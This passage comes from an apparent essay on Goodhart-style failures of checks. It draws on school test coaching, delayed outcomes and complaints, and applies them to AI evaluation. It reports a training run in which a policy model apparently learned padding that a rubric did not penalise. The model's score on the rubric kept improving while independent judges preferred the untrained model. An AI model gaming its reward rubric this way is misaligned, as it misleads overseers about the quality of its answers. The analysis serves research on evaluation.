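A second arithmetic test can reveal coaching, but it can't show whether pupils become less curious when a teacher replaces open discussion with arithmetic. If pupils really do get better at arithmetic, both scores rise by the same amount, however much their curiosity declines.

The national assessments of reading and mathematics could show whether Texas's scores in those subjects were inflated, but not whether students were learning less art or music. Klein and colleagues point out that the school day has a fixed length, so more time on test preparation often leaves less for other subjects. Even the real gain in fourth-grade mathematics may have come partly from time taken away from subjects that neither test covered.

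The self-internalization gap failed in the same way. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, although judges that didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on most prompts. The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect padding that the rubric doesn't penalise.

A check is more useful if nobody has to list in advance what it should detect. Open-ended human judgement comes closest to this. A person who reads a whole answer, or spends a day in a school, can object to something that no rubric mentions. But one reading can't reveal effects that take years to appear, and a reader can notice a slow decline only by comparing new answers with older ones.

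Delayed outcomes can reflect features that no test covers. IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability*, a research plan from the US government's education research institute, includes a comparison of test-score trends with pupils' later outcomes. If lost curiosity leads more pupils to give up studying, later records could show it. But these outcomes take time to appear and have many other causes. The job-training experiment that estimated real gains in earnings took seven years, and an AI developer who waited that long would be evaluating a model that few people still used.

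Complaints arrive sooner, and they can concern anything. Patients whose follow-up eye appointments kept being postponed could have complained even though no target covered those appointments. But people complain only about harm they notice and can trace to its source, so a reader who believes an invented quotation won't report it. Staff also have a reason to make complaining difficult if managers reward them for receiving few complaints. It is safer to investigate complaints than to use their number as a score.
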